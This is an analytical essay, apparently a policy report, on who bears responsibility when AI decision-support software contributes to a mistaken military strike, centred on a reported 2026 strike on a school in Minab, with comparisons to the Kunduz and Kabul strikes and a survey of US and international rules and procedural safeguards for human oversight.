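Premise 2 requires too much foresight. Drivers who know their brakes are worn are to blame for the crash when the brakes fail, even though they could not predict at which corner that would happen. Likewise, an officer who knows that a program performs poorly in snow can be to blame for a mistaken strike without knowing in advance which truck the program would mislabel.

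Premise 3 fits decision support badly. Nothing fires until a person approves, so somebody always has control in that sense. That person may still lack knowledge if the screen shows a label and a ranking but not the age of the evidence behind them. An army can narrow this gap in what the officer could find out by showing the officer more and allowing more time.

The mistake at Minab was also predictable, unlike the behavior that worried Matthias. It came from old records, which are an ordinary problem, and people had warned about these particular records. Language models fit his argument better. If a model leaves the most cautious option off a list, even its developers may be unable to explain why, and the officer may never learn that the option existed.

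### Commanders, designers and states

Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) disputes premise 3 even for autonomous weapons. The argument for a responsibility gap assumes that commanders have no control over whether a weapon does unjustified harm. Himmelreich replies that commanders can exercise control by giving or withholding an order, as they do when they send human soldiers who will make their own decisions.

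The reply is stronger for decision support. A commander decides whether to use the software, how many targets to process, and how many reviewers to assign. These choices determine whether a review lasts 72 seconds or ten minutes. But the commander also needs honest information about the tool. A commander who has heard only that 97 percent of the best tool's plans in a trial were viable may badly misjudge the risk.

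In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Schulzke assigns responsibility to the people who created a weapon and to the military and civilian officials along the chain of command who deploy it. This fits Minab, where the reported failures involved an intelligence agency as well as commanders. Each person may try to blame the others, but one person's blame does not reduce another's. If two people could each have prevented a death by doing their job, both can be fully to blame.

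Sparrow argues that developers may not be at fault if they told the buyer about a weapon's limits. Software companies that disclosed their products' limits could use the same defense, but in American courts they may not need it. After the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, victims' families sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims against both because they arose from combat.

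A state can answer for a mistaken strike even when no individual does. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. But no court decided whether the attack was lawful, and no member of the crew that shot the plane down had to defend their decisions at trial.

### The person closest to the failure

According to the gap argument, the danger is that nobody will be blamed. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes the opposite danger, that the human operator of an automated system will be blamed for its failure despite having had little control over what it did. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and Elish argues that an operator who takes the blame can similarly protect the system's reputation. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile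 Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused more on the operators' errors than on the machines that had confused them.

An approval button could leave a junior officer to answer for other people's decisions. If an army needs a name on every strike, the easiest way to get one is to have a junior officer click. The click would be easy to find afterward, while the decisions that made a proper check impossible might be spread over years of budgets and contracts.

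Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose a stricter test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

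"The system" here includes people and procedures as well as software. Judging by the published accounts, the targeting process for Minab failed the tracking condition. American commanders had a strong reason not to bomb schools, but the process did not respond to a fence and a painted playground.

The tracing condition is harder to judge. A person apparently approved the strike, but Bloomberg's sources said some users expected Maven to flag stale records. If the approving officer shared that expectation, the officer did not understand what the software could do. The process could still meet the condition if a more senior commander knew the software's limits and accepted responsibility for using it anyway.

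### Kunduz and Kabul

Two American strikes in Afghanistan show what has happened to people who made such decisions without an AI recommendation. On October 3, 2015, an AC-130 gunship fired on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz that was on the no-strike list, killing 42 people. According to the summary that US Central Command released in April 2016, the crew had taken off without a full briefing, and an equipment failure then cut off updates. The crew was looking for another building, but the coordinates pointed to an open field, so the crew settled on the hospital, which roughly matched the target's description.

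About a minute before firing, the crew sent its headquarters the hospital's coordinates. Headquarters staff had access to the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. The attack continued after hospital staff called to report it.

The military disciplined 16 people, one of them a general. The measures included removal from command, reprimands, counseling and retraining, but nobody faced criminal charges. Investigators found that some of the personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. Gen. Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said the failures were not war crimes because they were unintentional. Doctors Without Borders called the punishments out of proportion to the deaths and destruction.

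On August 29, 2021, during the American withdrawal from Kabul, a drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Analysts had followed Ahmadi's white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed it carried a bomb. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Gen. Mark Milley, at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake a week after the New York Times published a reconstruction of Ahmadi's day.

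Gen. Kenneth McKenzie, who then led Central Command, said he was "fully responsible". An Air Force review blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of the law of war, and in December the Pentagon decided not to punish anyone. Its spokesman said the strike did not result from negligence, misconduct or poor leadership.

A general can sincerely accept responsibility for a mistaken strike even when blaming him would be unfair, though his statement may seem empty if he suffers no penalty. Ramos, whose platoon shot two of its own soldiers after every source had agreed on the target, recalls immediately telling a commander that it was "my decision and my responsibility". If nobody was careless, punishing someone to satisfy the public would only create a scapegoat. In the Kabul case, however, the public has to take the military's word that nobody was careless.

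Neither case fits Elish's pattern neatly. The discipline for Kunduz reached a general as well as people closer to the attack, and after Kabul no individual took the blame. As these cases show, a human decision does not guarantee punishment, or even a prompt admission, but it does give investigators someone to question. They could reconstruct what the Kunduz crew saw, what it told headquarters and what headquarters missed. Software records can supply part of that account, but only a person can explain why the evidence seemed good enough.

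### Who has answered for Minab

The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. That standard is lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and the mission named the state, not an individual defendant. Yeung (2026), in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime*, quotes the finding as "launching indiscriminate attacks" that killed civilians or damaged civilian objects. EconoTimes instead quotes it as the crime of deliberately targeting a civilian object. Yeung's version is probably right, since several other accounts match it.

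The experts also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, the Associated Press reports in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This rules out a stray missile but makes the word "indiscriminate" harder to defend, because an indiscriminate attack is usually one not aimed at a specific military target, and the planners apparently thought they had one. According to Rona, the mission's answer is that the planners were reckless in failing to verify the target. Rona thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

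Lawyers, Guns & Money argues more narrowly that the strike clearly broke international law but would be a war crime only if someone had acted intentionally. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* says that whether a targeting error is a war crime depends heavily on the circumstances. The most important circumstance is whether the people who bypassed the warnings about old intelligence understood that the site might have become civilian. If they did, their conduct can reasonably be called reckless, but the public evidence does not settle whether they did.

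The mission asked the United States to compensate the victims fully and ensure that such acts do not happen again, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Both are forms of state responsibility and do not depend on finding an officer guilty, but the mission cannot enforce them. The White House criticized the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The investigators had written to Washington three times without a reply, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*.

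An international trial is unlikely. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the International Criminal Court, and the United States could veto a referral by the UN Security Council. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction with a special declaration, but that would also let prosecutors investigate Iranian officials, whom a UN mission accused of crimes against humanity.

That leaves the American military to investigate itself. Shalev reports that Adm. Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, conceded in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. By September the administration had still not directly accepted responsibility. In October Rep. Jason Crow asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a release date. No published account names anyone the military has punished. Just Security warns that signals from senior leaders can affect what an investigation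 examines and concludes, and notes that Hegseth has denounced "stupid rules of engagement".

Palantir says responsibility lies with its military customers, who control the data and decide what to strike. This is reasonable for the label on the school, because the government maintained that record. It is less convincing for the users' belief that Maven would catch outdated records. No published evidence shows whether Palantir's training or sales material encouraged that belief. If it did, the company shares the blame. If the users simply assumed it, the fault lies more with the commanders who gave them the software without explaining its limits.

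Klare reports that officials have blamed human error and too much trust in Maven. Both explanations blame the people at the screens, as Elish would expect, rather than whoever decided how many targets they had to process. Human Rights Watch's *US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026) called for a congressional hearing on how the military tells civilians from combatants, including AI's role.

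### When blame is fair

An officer can fairly be held responsible for approving a recommendation only if they know what the target is supposed to be, how old the evidence is, where it came from and how many civilians the strike is likely to harm. They must also know the software's main weaknesses, such as whether it fails to check the age of a record, but they do not need to understand the mathematics of the solver.

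The officer also needs enough time for a check that could reveal the mistake. For a building, that means looking at a recent image or a public map. If there isn't time for the check, the officer has to be free to refuse or postpone the strike without damaging their career. That freedom is worth little if a superior can send the target to a colleague who is more likely to approve it.

An officer who had the time and information to check a strike but approved it without looking deserves blame, whatever the software recommended. An officer who lacked either still had a duty to say so, and shares the blame if they quietly approved hundreds of targets they knew they could not check. The commander who set that pace after hearing the warnings deserves more of the blame. But a commander who relied in good faith on false assurances about the software has a partial excuse, and the people who gave those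 assurances should answer for them.

The public does not know who approved the Minab target, how long that person had to decide, or what was on the screen. Until the Pentagon releases those facts, nobody outside it can judge whether blaming that person would be fair.

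## Laws and policies on human oversight

The law of war binds the officer who approves a recommended strike, whether the recommendation came from a person or from software, but few rules govern the recommendation itself. Most rules on military AI concern autonomous weapons, and they usually don't apply to a headquarters that uses software to draft plans, rank targets or choose weapons if a person approves each result. The rules that cover decision support are mostly voluntary, or are policies that a defense ministry applies to itself.

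### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This is weaker than requiring a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that Pentagon policy did not contain the phrase "human in the loop", and the revision did not add it. Instead, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before units receive it. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks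 are exempt from this review. The exemption makes sense for defenses against a missile 30 seconds away, but it would probably also cover the Patriot batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

Recommendation software falls largely outside the directive, which applies only to weapon systems. Maven, for example, finds targets and ranks units but does not fire weapons. The directive does cover some recommendation functions, since a semi-autonomous weapon can include functions that point out possible targets to an operator or rank the ones the operator has selected. It therefore covers a target-ranking program built into a missile launcher, but probably not the same program on a laptop at headquarters.

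That distinction has practical consequences, because a weapon system covered by the directive must:

- pass realistic tests, including tests against an enemy that adapts
- show its operators clearly what it is doing, using data sources that staff can audit
- have operators whom the military has certified as trained in its use
- undergo monitoring, so that the military knows when a change in the design or the surroundings calls for new tests.

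All four requirements would be reasonable for Maven. Training in the software's limits might have corrected some users' belief that it would flag outdated records. Monitoring for changes would have raised the question of whether to retest the software when developers added language models, and again when the Pentagon ordered the removal of Claude. But the mistake about the school in Minab was in an intelligence database, so extending the directive to Maven would have helped only if the audit had checked the age of the records Maven used.

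The Pentagon enforces its directive on autonomous weapons itself and can rewrite it without Congress. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the process, but set no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Decision-support systems do have to follow the Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, under which staff remain responsible for the AI they use, but the principles set no minimum review time or acceptable error rate.

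CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a separate weapon system. Rules for weapons would then cover this software as well as the launcher. But Maven, which is software of this kind, now also handles logistics and budgets, so the proposal would subject functions such as budgeting to weapons reviews they don't need. A rule that applies to particular functions, such as ranking targets, would be easier to use than one that classifies a whole platform.

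### The memorandum of June 5, 2026

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December. It may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without releasing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex by the same date, so the public may never see some of the rules.

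Unlike the directive, the memorandum applies to AI throughout the military and the intelligence agencies, including decision support. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" means people can monitor a system's operation and results and correct it when needed. This standard is useful for a targeting tool if someone checks the results often enough. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.

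The memorandum says little about who must approve what, and it does not require a person to approve a strike. It makes commanders accountable for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. Agency heads carry out the memorandum and answer to the president. It creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

It also rescinded a Biden-era memorandum and the 2024 guidance issued with it, which had barred agencies from removing the human from decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The head of Strategic Command has given an assurance that a human will stay in the loop. That may still be American practice, but a commander's assurance is easier to change than a written ban.

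Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as a more cautious stance after an early period of deregulation. The civil-liberties group EPIC disagrees. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the text pays only "lip service" to rights. Klare's reading fits the demands for testing and control, but EPIC has the better case on human approval, because the memorandum withdrew one specific rule and left its replacement to a directive that nobody outside the government may have seen.

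### What Congress proposed

Congress worked on firmer rules in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual bill that sets defense policy. The Senate committee's draft spelled out what human control requires, while the House draft specified which software it covered, a difference that matters for decision support.

The Senate draft, which the Armed Services Committee finished on June 10, would have written the directive's phrase about human judgment into law and required designs that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, credit the provision to Sen. Mark Kelly. Most of the surrounding text came from a bill by Sens. Chris Coons and Jack Reed,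 and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

The draft also spelled out what the systems would need:

- supervision by a human operator
- a way to intervene or stop the system, and a fail-safe that returns it to manual control
- enough data for the operator to monitor it
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of each target
- compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

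Most of these rules suit a weapon in flight better than a list on a screen. An officer reading a ranked list can already stop by not clicking, so a stop button adds nothing. The records would be very useful, because they could show whether Maven assessed the Minab site itself or only sorted a list that planners had given it.

The Senate draft would require the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The administration's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Because realistic testing is expensive, the cut could reduce the requirement to a formality even if it passed unchanged.

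The draft would also create a repository for incidents, covering system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Its usefulness for decision support depends on what counts as a failure. If Maven correctly sorted a list that contained a mislabeled school, Palantir could say the software worked as designed, and the incident might never enter the repository. A definition based on the harm, or on the user's mistaken reliance, would include such cases. The House Armed Services Committee's draft included a similar program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

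The Senate draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would still allow software to propose nuclear targets or options for a person to choose from, even if a president had only ten minutes to choose. Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill that would also ban AI in nuclear targeting, but the committee did not adopt that provision.

Only the House draft clearly covered planning and weapon pairing. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about using force. The draft named operational planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendations. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank,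 called this a "big change." He said planning software needs attention because the many planners on a traditional staff have different expertise and check each other's work, while a single program may weigh the same considerations without anyone being able to see how.

The House draft let the Pentagon decide most of the content of the required guidelines, so a department that wanted few constraints could comply by writing lenient ones. Combining the House's list of functions with the Senate's requirements would have produced a stronger rule than either draft.

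Sens. Elissa Slotkin and Adam Schiff each introduced their own bill on military AI. Liang notes that the Democratic senators' separate proposals protected Americans from domestic surveillance in more detail than the committee's text did. Kelly and Sen. Tom Cotton, a Republican, won a provision requiring the Pentagon to assess how AI affects essential military skills, which reviewers need to catch the software's mistakes. Kelly also sought AI amendments to the annual intelligence bill. That bill governs agencies such as the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose database mislabeled the school.

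### The December compromise

Negotiators released a compromise on December 8. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) describes it as a product of the committee's own bill and the version the House passed on July 22. The compromise was still a bill, so none of its provisions was in force.

It is not yet clear which of the AI rules survived. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the title on research and testing lists autonomy requirements for unmanned ships and a pilot program on data security for AI systems, but no rules on human judgment or targeting software. Their absence is only weak evidence that negotiators dropped them, because the House committee had put its AI provisions in a later title on cyberspace. The research title also lists a "test and evaluation repository", but nothing in its name suggests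 that this is the Senate's repository of incidents. The intelligence bill became a separate division of the compromise, and it is also unclear whether Kelly's amendments to that bill survived.

Early coverage focused on spending and the war with Iran. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reports that the compromise defense bill sets no limits on the war. On October 22, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging negotiators to include robust limits on military use of AI.

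Some duties are already law, whether or not the new bill passes. The defense act for fiscal 2026 created a committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The act also requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses. These duties can apply to a language model that drafts courses of action, but they concern how the department evaluates and buys its models and set no minimum time for an officer to review a target.

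### When the supplier sets conditions

An AI supplier can also impose limits through its contract. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without a person, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in doing either, but objected to a private company deciding how the military could use a tool it had bought, when, in its view, the law already set the limits. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that could expose the military to sabotage or spying, and began removing Claude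 from its systems.

Neither restriction would have limited Claude's decision-support work inside Maven, because Anthropic's terms allowed a person to act on the results. If Claude helped produce the target list for the first day of the war, as some reports suggest, that use complied with the restrictions the company was defending.

Both sides had a reasonable concern. A commander needs to know that software will not stop working during an operation because a supplier disapproves or because a content filter cuts it off, as happened in MA-Bench. But the supplier may know better than the buyer where its model fails, and its refusal is one of the few checks that the Pentagon cannot waive on its own. That check is fragile because it binds only that company's model, the public has no say in it, and a competitor may accept the terms the first company rejected.

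The June memorandum settled the matter in the government's favor. It requires contracts to prevent companies from blocking or disabling AI systems the military depends on, or materially modifying them without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

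The control over modifications benefits safety because it could prevent a supplier from quietly replacing a model the military has tested with one it hasn't. It could also delay the repair of a newly discovered fault while officials decide whether to approve the change.

### International proposals

No treaty deals specifically with military decision support. The obvious place to look for a binding rule, the European Union's AI Act, excludes systems used only for military purposes. Other instruments do reach decision support, but with little force behind them:

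| Instrument | Does it cover decision support? | What it asks for | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, 2023 | Yes, by name | Testing, training, and senior oversight of high-consequence uses | Voluntary |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Yes | Appropriate human involvement, and human control over nuclear decisions | Voluntary |
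| UN resolutions on military AI, 2024 and 2025 | Yes | Reports and talks among states | No rules for armed forces |
| UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons | No | Limits on weapons that select and engage targets | No treaty in force |
| Red Cross recommendations | Yes | Human judgment in decisions about the use of force | Advice to states |
| British policy JSP 936, 2024 | Yes | Risk assessment, testing and named senior officers | Binding within the defense ministry |

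The United States launched the Political Declaration, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Its definition of military AI expressly includes decision-support systems as well as weapons. It asks states to train the people who use or approve such systems so that they understand the systems' limits and the risk of automation bias is reduced. This request addresses the right problem, but nobody checks whether the endorsing states have acted on it.

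REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of summits that began in The Hague in 2023. About 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint for Action at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing document. The United States and China, the states whose practice matters most, were among those that did not sign.

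The long-running UN talks in Geneva cover only autonomous weapons. In December 2024, the General Assembly opened a separate track by asking states for their views on other military uses of AI. The Secretary-General reported on the replies in 2025, and late that year the Assembly voted to hold informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The separate track keeps decision support from being overlooked in the debate over autonomous weapons, but it also lets governments discuss the subject for years without agreeing to do anything.

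The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, has asked states to adopt binding limits on autonomous weapons. It advises that decision-support software should help people make the judgments the law requires without replacing those judgments. An officer should be able to question an output and compare it with other information. The ICRC has also argued that armed forces could use the time that software saves to take more care over civilians. For example, a force could use that time to obtain new satellite images instead of adding targets to its list.

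Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, has been in force since November 2024. It applies to AI throughout the defense ministry, so it covers a targeting tool whether or not the tool counts as a weapon. Projects must assess their ethical risks, and riskier ones need approval at a higher level. Named senior officers are responsible for ensuring that both requirements are met. One weakness the policy shares with the American directive is that the ministry that wants the software also decides whether the risk is acceptable.

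Article 36 legal reviews could provide a binding rule if the states that accept them agreed to include decision support.

### Are the rules too vague to follow?

Critics say that rules like these cannot guide anyone. Liang notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means, which leaves the scope of the rules in dispute.

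One headquarters might give its reviewers ten minutes and a recent image for each target, while another gives them 72 seconds and a label. Both could report that their staff exercised "an appropriate level of judgment". The second report would be wrong, but the phrase sets no minimum for time or information that would show this.

There is a good case for some flexibility. A ten-minute minimum for human review would be far too long for a crew facing an incoming missile and too short for a strike on a building next to a hospital. Laws often use broad standards for this reason. For example, drivers and doctors have to take "reasonable care", and courts have worked out what that means over thousands of cases.

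Courts do not interpret what "appropriate" means in Directive 3000.09, and no other body outside the department publishes decisions on it. Because the standard is also broad, officers get little guidance from it and critics have little to cite. The Pentagon could fix much of this without a uniform rule by stating, for each type of mission, what a reviewer must see and how many targets one person may handle in an hour. Congress or an inspector could then compare these requirements with what a headquarters did.

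A rule can also be vague about what it covers. The phrase "materially influence" in the House draft could cover even a weather forecast. The draft makes its scope clearer by listing examples such as target development and weaponeering. The list will omit some future tools, but program managers can use it now to tell whether a ranking program is covered.

### Do the rules cost too much speed?

The June memorandum says that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" while rivals adopted military AI with little regard for human oversight. Retired Lt. Gen. Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, makes a more moderate version of the argument. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI in mission and target planning "begs for legislative oversight", but worried that officials would be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improved.

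Bender's worry is realistic. Suppose a review takes 90 days and a supplier releases a better version every 30 days. By the time officers receive an approved version, three newer ones exist, and one of them may fix a mistake that remains in the approved version. Requiring a full senior review of every update would be a poor rule for decision support. The Pentagon could instead rerun a fixed set of tests on each update, and save the full review for when a system gains a new function or is used in unfamiliar surroundings.

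How much an oversight measure delays a strike also depends on when officers carry it out. Testing and training happen mostly before a war and add nothing to the time for each strike. Software can record the reasons for a recommendation almost instantly. A minimum review time causes the most delay, so an army could set a longer one for fixed sites than for mobile launchers.

Matching rivals that ignore oversight may not always be worthwhile, even though they may gain speed that could decide who fires first in some battles. A rule that prevents a staff from bombing a school also avoids wasting missiles and spares the country diplomatic damage and months of investigation.

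The June memorandum's annual review of the directive gives the Pentagon a chance to loosen rules that have become unnecessary and tighten those that have failed. To do this well, officials would need to know how often each tool was wrong in use and how often a reviewer noticed the error.

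## Checks built into procedure and software

A headquarters can change its own procedures without waiting for a law. Most of the safeguards below need few resources, and some existed in a weaker form before the strike on Minab. They differ mainly in whether they bring in new evidence, which matters because reviewers who only reread a wrong record will usually approve it.

### Age limits on target data

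An age limit guards against outdated records. Each target's file includes the date someone last confirmed what the site is. When that date is too old, the software removes the target from the available list until an analyst reconfirms it.

The Pentagon's target-development platform already displayed alerts about old intelligence before the war, and senior commanders bypassed them. An effective limit on the age of intelligence therefore has to block the target, and only a named senior officer should be able to lift the block, with a written reason. The limit also has to require new evidence before a file counts as current. Analysts reviewed the Minab building several times without updating its entry, so if a review alone had been enough, the file would have looked current.

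Suppose that a force keeps files on 10,000 fixed sites, that 1 percent of sites change use each year, and that an analyst needs half an hour to check a site against a new image and never misses a change:

| Age limit | Checks per year | Analyst hours per year | Average share of files that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,000 | 500 | 4.9% |
| 2 years | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1.0% |
| 1 year | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.5% |
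| 3 months | 40,000 | 20,000 | 0.1% |

If each analyst works about 1,700 hours a year, a one-year limit would require three analysts and a three-month limit twelve. Analysts miss things and satellite time is scarce, so the actual burden would be greater, but it would still be small for an organization that employs thousands of people to gather intelligence and build target lists.

### A second source

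Checking a record against a second source can catch errors that were there from the start as well as information that has gone out of date. The government already has some of these sources, but at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the main target database, according to Los Angeles Times reporting summarized by The Decoder. If the tool that held the 2019 note about the school had been connected, it would have shown planners the correction.

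An article in Defense One (2026) argues, by inference from early reports, that Central Command apparently did not check the Defense Intelligence Agency's data against the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's because it was targeting too quickly to do so. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

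Software can do some of this checking with few people. It can compare a target's coordinates with the no-strike list in a fraction of a second, which would probably have stopped the attack on the Kunduz hospital, since the hospital was on the list. The check works only for places that someone has added to the list.

A public map covers many more places. Some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and having a person review any mismatch. Suppose the comparison wrongly flags 5 percent of 1,000 lawful targets because a clinic or mosque stands nearby. If each of the 50 false alarms takes ten minutes to review, 20 reviewers could clear them all in 25 minutes.

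Public maps have gaps, especially in closed countries, so a blank space on the map is not evidence that an area has no civilians. Because an enemy could also label a barracks as a school, a match should send the target to an analyst rather than be treated as proof of what the building is.

### What Central Command changed after Minab

Central Command has adopted versions of several of these checks. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting from September 2026, the command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes to the software. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts determine whether a building is in military or civilian use. The command also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

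These changes address the right failure. The open-source material is probably the most valuable, because people outside the military produced it, so it is less likely to repeat the military's mistakes. But the only public evidence that the changes work is the report that they caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many anomalies they flagged, how many of those were real errors, or how many errors they missed.

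Pentagon officials stress that Maven doesn't remove targets by itself, so an officer in a hurry may be able to ignore a flag, as commanders ignored the earlier alerts. Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases, so what went wrong with the 2019 note could happen again. If an analyst confirms that a site is now a school but records it only in Maven, a planner using another tool may still see the site listed as a naval base.

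### When a second AI check is independent

Whether a second AI's check on the first one's output amounts to a second opinion depends on what the two share.

When a record is out of date, using different data for the second check matters more than using a different model. Two models from rival companies will both approve the school as a target if they rely on the same old label. One model used twice can do better if the second check includes a public map. When an image has been misread, a different model helps more, although two models trained on similar images may both fail in snow. The second check should also run without the first check's answer, since a model given the answer "naval base" may favor evidence that supports it.

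This is hard to judge from outside in Maven's case. According to Palantir documentation quoted by CSIS, its screens share "a live, synchronized view of the Battlespace". A shared map prevents confusion, but it also spreads any error in the shared data to every screen at once. Having many data feeds does not protect a particular building if only one of them identifies what the building is.

A staff can measure how independent two checks are by planting known errors. Suppose testers put 100 mislabeled sites into a practice list and each check misses 20. If the misses were unrelated, about four sites would get past both. If 15 get past both, the second check has caught only five of the 20 that the first one missed, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. The staff can easily repeat the test after every software update. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, and testers may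 not anticipate the next kind of error that matters.

### Showing the evidence and its uncertainty

A recommendation can lose its caveats before it reaches the approving officer. To prevent this, the entry for each target should show the age and source of the evidence, the analyst's confidence, and any assumption that would change the ranking if false.

Much of this information already exists. The Joint Chiefs' manual on target development has guidelines for citing sources in an electronic target folder, which holds the evidence that a building is what the staff believes it is, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*. The manual warns that failures of due diligence can have "negative strategic repercussions" (Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*). But if a ranked list only links to the folder,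 an officer with 72 seconds may not open it.

Confidence is harder to display because the words for it have no agreed meanings. If "high confidence" means 80 percent to one analyst and 95 percent to another, a list of 100 such targets could contain 20 mistakes or five. The Department of Defense OIG (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general, found that the Joint Staff had not standardized the confidence levels an officer needs before treating a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that it only had to standardize the terminology, and had done so in doctrine. The inspector general answered that doctrine is only advisory.

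The same office, the Department of Defense OIG, had issued a classified advisory on February 12, 2026, sixteen days before the strike on Minab. The advisory is listed publicly as *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*.

Experiments give little reason to expect that explanations or confidence scores alone will improve reviewers' decisions. But a reviewer can act on an image's date by asking for a newer image, and reading the date takes a few seconds.

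### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who sees the software's label first, such as "naval facility, rank 3", may look for reasons to agree with it. Under a judge-first rule, the reviewer examines the images and other raw evidence and records what the site appears to be before seeing the label. If the reviewer's judgment differs from the label, the case goes to another person.

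The identification experiments described earlier cannot show how much judging first helps, because all the participants did so. The case for it rests on reasoning and on related findings, such as those on the students who chose the wrong missile when shown a faulty ranking. Judging first also takes more work than any display, since each reviewer has to repeat the analysis.

A staff could apply the rule to a random tenth of its targets. For a list of 1,000, that means 100 blind reviews, which 20 people could finish in 50 minutes at ten minutes per review. The sample would directly catch only about a tenth of the errors. But it would show how often reviewers and software disagree, and a high rate would be a reason to check the rest.

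Red teams do something similar for whole plans. They argue against a plan and look for other explanations of the evidence, including the possibility that the target is not what it seems. The Army reopened its red-team school and held a first course in fall 2023, but later stopped paying for instructors. The Joint Staff told the inspector general that it was exploring replacement training with the University at Albany.

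### Options that really differ

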